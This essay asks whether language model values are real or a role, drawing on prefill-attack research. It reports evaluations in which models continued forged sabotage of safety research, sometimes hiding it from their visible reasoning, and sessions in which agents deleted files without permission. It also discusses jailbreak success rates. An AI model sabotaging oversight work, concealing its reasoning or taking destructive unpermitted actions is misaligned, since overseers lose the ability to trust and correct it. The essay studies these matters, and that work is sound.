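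A prefill comes from outside the network, but it works because of the network's own habit of continuing text, so it's unclear whether what blocks the values is outside the network or part of it. Choi argues that only something outside an object can stop it from showing a disposition it still has. On this view, a glass with an internal mechanism that would always save it from a blow isn't fragile. Several other philosophers disagree. If Choi is right, people who locate the values in the network can't excuse its failures by blaming its habits. They might do better to locate the values in the assistant character, since the network's habits could then count as something outside it.

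David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the characteristic way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This account allows for degrees, so a glass that would survive in a few odd situations is still fragile. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is very hard to say how to count the cases or how much weight to give each one.

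The same difficulty arises with prefills, because a model's overall refusal rate depends on how often they are used. Suppose a model refuses 99% of plain harmful requests and 10% of prefilled ones. If one harmful request in a thousand has a prefill, the model refuses 98.9% of them overall. If half do, it refuses 54.5%. The first mix might resemble ordinary use and the second an attacker's use, and the theory gives no basis for deciding which one reveals the model's character.

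Even without agreement on how to weigh the evidence, some patterns of failure are easier to excuse than others. It is reasonable to think a prefill is suppressing a disposition the model still has if the disposition returns when the pressure of the supplied text is relieved, as refusal often does when researchers reinsert the assistant header. This explanation is stronger if the model also shows the disposition without a prefill. It would not explain a model that continued harmful text even after time to think, misjudged the same text when someone else had written it, and helped with similar requests without a prefill.

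### Traits as consistent behavior

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define a model's traits by its behavior, without addressing what underlies that behavior. They score the model's responses to a set of inputs, for example by the percentage of questions it answers truthfully. The closer the scores stay to one value from sample to sample, the more consistently the model has the trait. A character is a collection of such traits.

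This definition does not distinguish a value from a role that the model plays reliably. Mask theorists will find that frustrating, but they then have to say what else a value needs. The definition also has the weighting problem, since whether a model has a trait always depends on which set of inputs is chosen.

Ward and colleagues also distinguish *stationary* traits, which stay the same whatever the model appears to have done earlier in a conversation, from *reflective* traits, which mirror that earlier conduct. To tell the two apart, they gave models multiple-choice questions with a harmful and a harmless answer. They filled in the earlier answers at random, so that some histories contained many more harmful answers than others, and then had the model answer more questions.

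The average harmfulness of GPT-4's answers didn't depend on the history, while an older GPT-3 model copied whatever conduct it was shown. GPT-4's truthfulness was less stable. After ten mostly untruthful answers, its average truthfulness barely changed, but its answers became much less consistent, and after longer untruthful histories it began to mirror them. The other models didn't, perhaps because only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern.

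In the same model, harmlessness could remain stable under a fabricated history while truthfulness weakened, and greater ability to learn from context made one trait less stable. This is a reason to avoid a single verdict on whether a model's character is a mask, although the models are old and choosing between two finished answers is much easier than stopping in mid-sentence.

### Settling conflicts between norms

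Consistent behavior can come from habit as well as judgment. Millière (2025), in *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment*, argues that current training produces only habit. Millière uses "shallow" more broadly than Qi and colleagues, whose finding about the first few tokens is part of Millière's evidence.

Developers train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms often conflict. People can usually settle such conflicts by reasoning. The philosopher W. D. Ross gives the example of someone who could prevent a serious accident by breaking a promise to be somewhere. The promise still counts for something, but on reflection preventing the accident counts for more. According to Millière, a language model has no comparable process. It follows whichever trained disposition the wording of the request activates most strongly, so an attacker can get it to comply with a harmful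 request by making helpfulness more prominent. Developers can train the model against each new attack, but the training helps only with similar requests.

To really deliberate, a model would have to notice when norms conflict, even in unfamiliar situations, judge how much each norm matters there, settle the conflict on principle, and act on the result. Millière found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, often failed at the last step. It sometimes mentioned safety concerns in its reasoning but still included harmful content in its answer.

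This argument does not come close to establishing the mask view. Millière defines alignment by behavior to avoid deciding what it would take for a model to have moral values, and someone can hold a value without being good at weighing it against others. A prefill also removes the point at which the model would ordinarily decide, without presenting it with competing norms or a reason to help.

Millière concedes that people also fall for manipulation, but mainly when time pressure, stress or a heavy workload keeps them from deliberating. This part of the argument also helps the other side, because a model that has to continue from the middle of a sentence has little chance to deliberate either. If it has values that it could apply on reflection, giving it time to deliberate should help it resist.

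The claim that models can't settle such conflicts is also based on the systems of early 2025. Even then, Millière considered deliberative alignment promising. This is OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written safety policies before answering. It reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals in OpenAI's o1, though the most effective jailbreaks in one benchmark still worked 28% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 later corrected most forged reasoning about everyday ethics, which would be hard just by reacting to alarming words.

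### Preferences where no assistant is speaking

Some tests avoid the reply that the test is unfair, because they don't forge anything the assistant has done. In one, Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the *user's* side of a conversation. The user proposed to flip a coin to decide whether the assistant would solve a simple probability problem about dice (heads) or write a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The text stopped just before the result.

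The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues then built 50 versions by pairing five tasks the model liked with five it disliked and swapping which side of the coin went with each. The model still gave a substantially higher probability to the side tied to the task it liked. The base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%, so the preference must have come from post-training, even though post-training concentrates on the assistant's turns.

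In the other test, which is closer to a prefill, Marks and colleagues began weapon-making instructions outside any dialogue, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always abandoned them. Millière expects a base model to continue a similar title with plausible and possibly accurate instructions. So the usual explanation of prefills, that a network continues whatever text it is given, can't fully explain what happens with the most dangerous material.

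Marks and colleagues describe three ways to explain both results:

- The network itself has taken on preferences that match the assistant's.
- The network has learned to write stories in which events tend to go as the assistant would like.
- The assistant's traits have leaked into everything the network writes, including other speakers' lines, although all the goals still belong to the assistant.

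They also mention that post-training might add something like a content filter to an otherwise neutral simulator. A filter would explain the abandoned instructions more easily than the coin, since "tails" is not a dangerous word.

Only the first explanation attributes values to the network itself. But all three are hard to reconcile with the claim that the assistant's preferences are a mask called up by context, because here those preferences affected text that the assistant wasn't writing. The leakage explanation is the most compatible with the mask view, but it implies that the network never completely stops playing the assistant.

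The coin result is an odd sign of a value, however. A good forecaster would give each side of a fair coin an even chance, so the preference has made the model's prediction worse. People make the same mistake when they overestimate the chances of outcomes they want. The result is evidence that the preference extends beyond the assistant's turn, but not that the model would act on it whatever the consequences or use it to correct itself.

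### Sabotage already under way

Another kind of test also forges the model's earlier actions but gives the model more room to change course. Researchers supply a history in which an AI agent has already begun to undermine its assigned work, and watch what the model does next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a limited group of partners in April 2026, reports such a test by outside evaluators. The models acted as research agents inside an AI company, and the supplied history contained small acts that compromised safety research.

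| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |

Without such a forged history, the evaluators saw no sabotage by Mythos Preview. In a separate study at the UK AI Security Institute, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) also found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by any of four models. The Mythos Preview result calls for some caution, because the model could often tell these tests from real use when asked. But like a harmful prefill, a forged history does seem to bring out behavior that the model doesn't otherwise show.

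The rates are still much lower than for most prefill attacks. If the network just continued whichever speaker best fit the text, a record of sabotage should lead to more sabotage in most runs, but it did so in at most 12%. Someone who thinks alignment is a mask can answer that a few small acts are weaker evidence about the speaker than an opening that complies with a flagrantly harmful request. The agent also reaches a natural stopping point after each action. And one would hope that an agent that cared about the research would report the sabotage or repair the damage, but a model that doesn't actively continue the sabotage hasn't necessarily done either.

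In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output didn't match its private reasoning, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. This mismatch suggests concealment, which is more troubling than how often the model continued. Inertia would explain why a model finishes a task that it seems to have started, but not why it hides what it is doing. Concealment fits better with a network that is continuing the text as a saboteur would.

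Anthropic was disappointed by the result but considers it a fairly narrow weakness. The company judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by nearly every other measure, and the model had become less cooperative with prefills about conventional misuse such as weapons. Resisting one kind of prefill evidently doesn't guarantee resisting another. This pattern fits several narrow dispositions better than one general commitment that governs them all.

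In a further experiment, Anthropic took real programming sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session off just before that point and had both models choose the next action. Mythos Preview behaved less destructively than Opus 4.6 on both sets of sessions, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the session. Both models acted destructively less than 50% of the time, even though every session had originally led to a destructive action.

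### A better prefill test

A test that could separate the two views would combine features that researchers have mostly used one at a time. It could build on the method of Ward and colleagues, who controlled what the model appeared to have done already and then measured how consistent its next answers were with that behavior. The prefills might be 5, 25, 100 and 500 tokens long, and the harms might range from dodging a train fare to a mass poisoning. A longer prefill is stronger evidence that the speaker is one who complies, but it also makes the harm more obvious.

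The source of the prefilled text should vary too, with some in the model's own style, some from another model and some from people. The two sides have reason to expect opposite results. If the network is working out who is speaking, an unfamiliar style should make a change of speaker more believable, so the model should be more likely to continue. If the model is instead being fooled by a forgery, an unfamiliar style should make the forgery easier to spot and the model more likely to stop. Wang and colleagues found that rewriting a forged opinion made essentially no difference to resistance. If that held for harmful text, the result would give little support to either side.

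The same test needs harmless text that contradicts the model's preferences, such as praise for a kind of game it dislikes, and it needs the base model for comparison. Let A be the percentage of prefills that the assistant model abandons, and B the percentage that its base model abandons. Then:

harm-specific recovery = (A_harmful − B_harmful) − (A_harmless − B_harmless)

Suppose the assistant abandons 45% of harmful prefills and 15% of unwelcome harmless ones, while the base model abandons 10% of each. Harm-specific recovery is then (45 − 10) − (15 − 10), or 30 percentage points. Subtracting the base model's rates accounts for text that would have drifted from the prefill anyway. Subtracting the harmless results accounts for a general tendency to abandon prefills. The judges would have to distinguish abandoning a prefill from lapsing into nonsense, which base models often do when researchers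 disrupt them.

A positive score could still come from a reflex triggered by alarming words. To check, researchers could pair requests where the same opening is right for one and wrong for the other. An answer that begins by explaining how a drug overdose affects the body is appropriate for a nurse treating a patient, but not for someone who has just announced a plan to kill a relative. A model with judgment should continue the answer to the nurse and abandon the other. This would also test whether the model can weigh helpfulness against harm, the ability Millière thinks is missing.

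Models should get different amounts of time to reflect. Some would continue the prefilled reply at once, some would get space to reason partway through it, and some would get a new turn. A neutral interruption of the same length would be the control, since almost any disturbance can stop some models from continuing.

Finally, the researchers should record when and how a model recovers, not just whether the finished reply contains harmful text. A model with a 10% chance of stopping at each sentence would still write ten harmful sentences without stopping 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a model with a 1% chance. Counting any harmful text as a failure would make the two models look equally bad.

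Stopping is also the least that a value would require. Researchers could look for more by adapting a test that Ward and colleagues use for intentions. If a model tells someone having a heart attack to call an ambulance, they ask whether its advice changes once an ambulance is on the way, for instance to taking aspirin. If it does, the model was aiming to get an ambulance called. Similarly, after a harmful prefill about poisoning someone, researchers could add that the person has already swallowed the poison. A model aiming to prevent harm should switch to first aid advice, while one that had only learned to refuse might just refuse again.

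| What the researchers vary or measure | What a mask theorist should expect | What a defender of real values should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer text entrenches the complying speaker | Recovery levels off or rises as the harm becomes plain |
| Severity | Little effect beyond the kinds of harm covered in training | More recovery from graver harms, including unfamiliar ones |
| Source | An unfamiliar style makes the model follow more | An unfamiliar style makes the model follow less |
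| Harmless unwelcome text | The model abandons it about as often as harmful text | The model abandons harmful text more often |
| Base model | It behaves much like the assistant once the prefill is in place | It recovers much less from harmful text |
| Time to reflect | The reasoning justifies what the speaker has started | The reasoning leads the model to stop |
| Manner of recovery | A stock refusal, if anything | A correction, and help for anyone in danger |

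Both sides would have to commit to predictions before seeing the results. Otherwise, a mask theorist could explain any recovery by saying that training had made the role very firm, and a defender of lasting values could explain any failure by finding another kind of packing. The rows on reflection and on the manner of recovery are probably the most informative, because a model could do well on most of the others with a good detector for dangerous text.

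Outsiders could run this test on any open-weight model whose developer has also released the base version.
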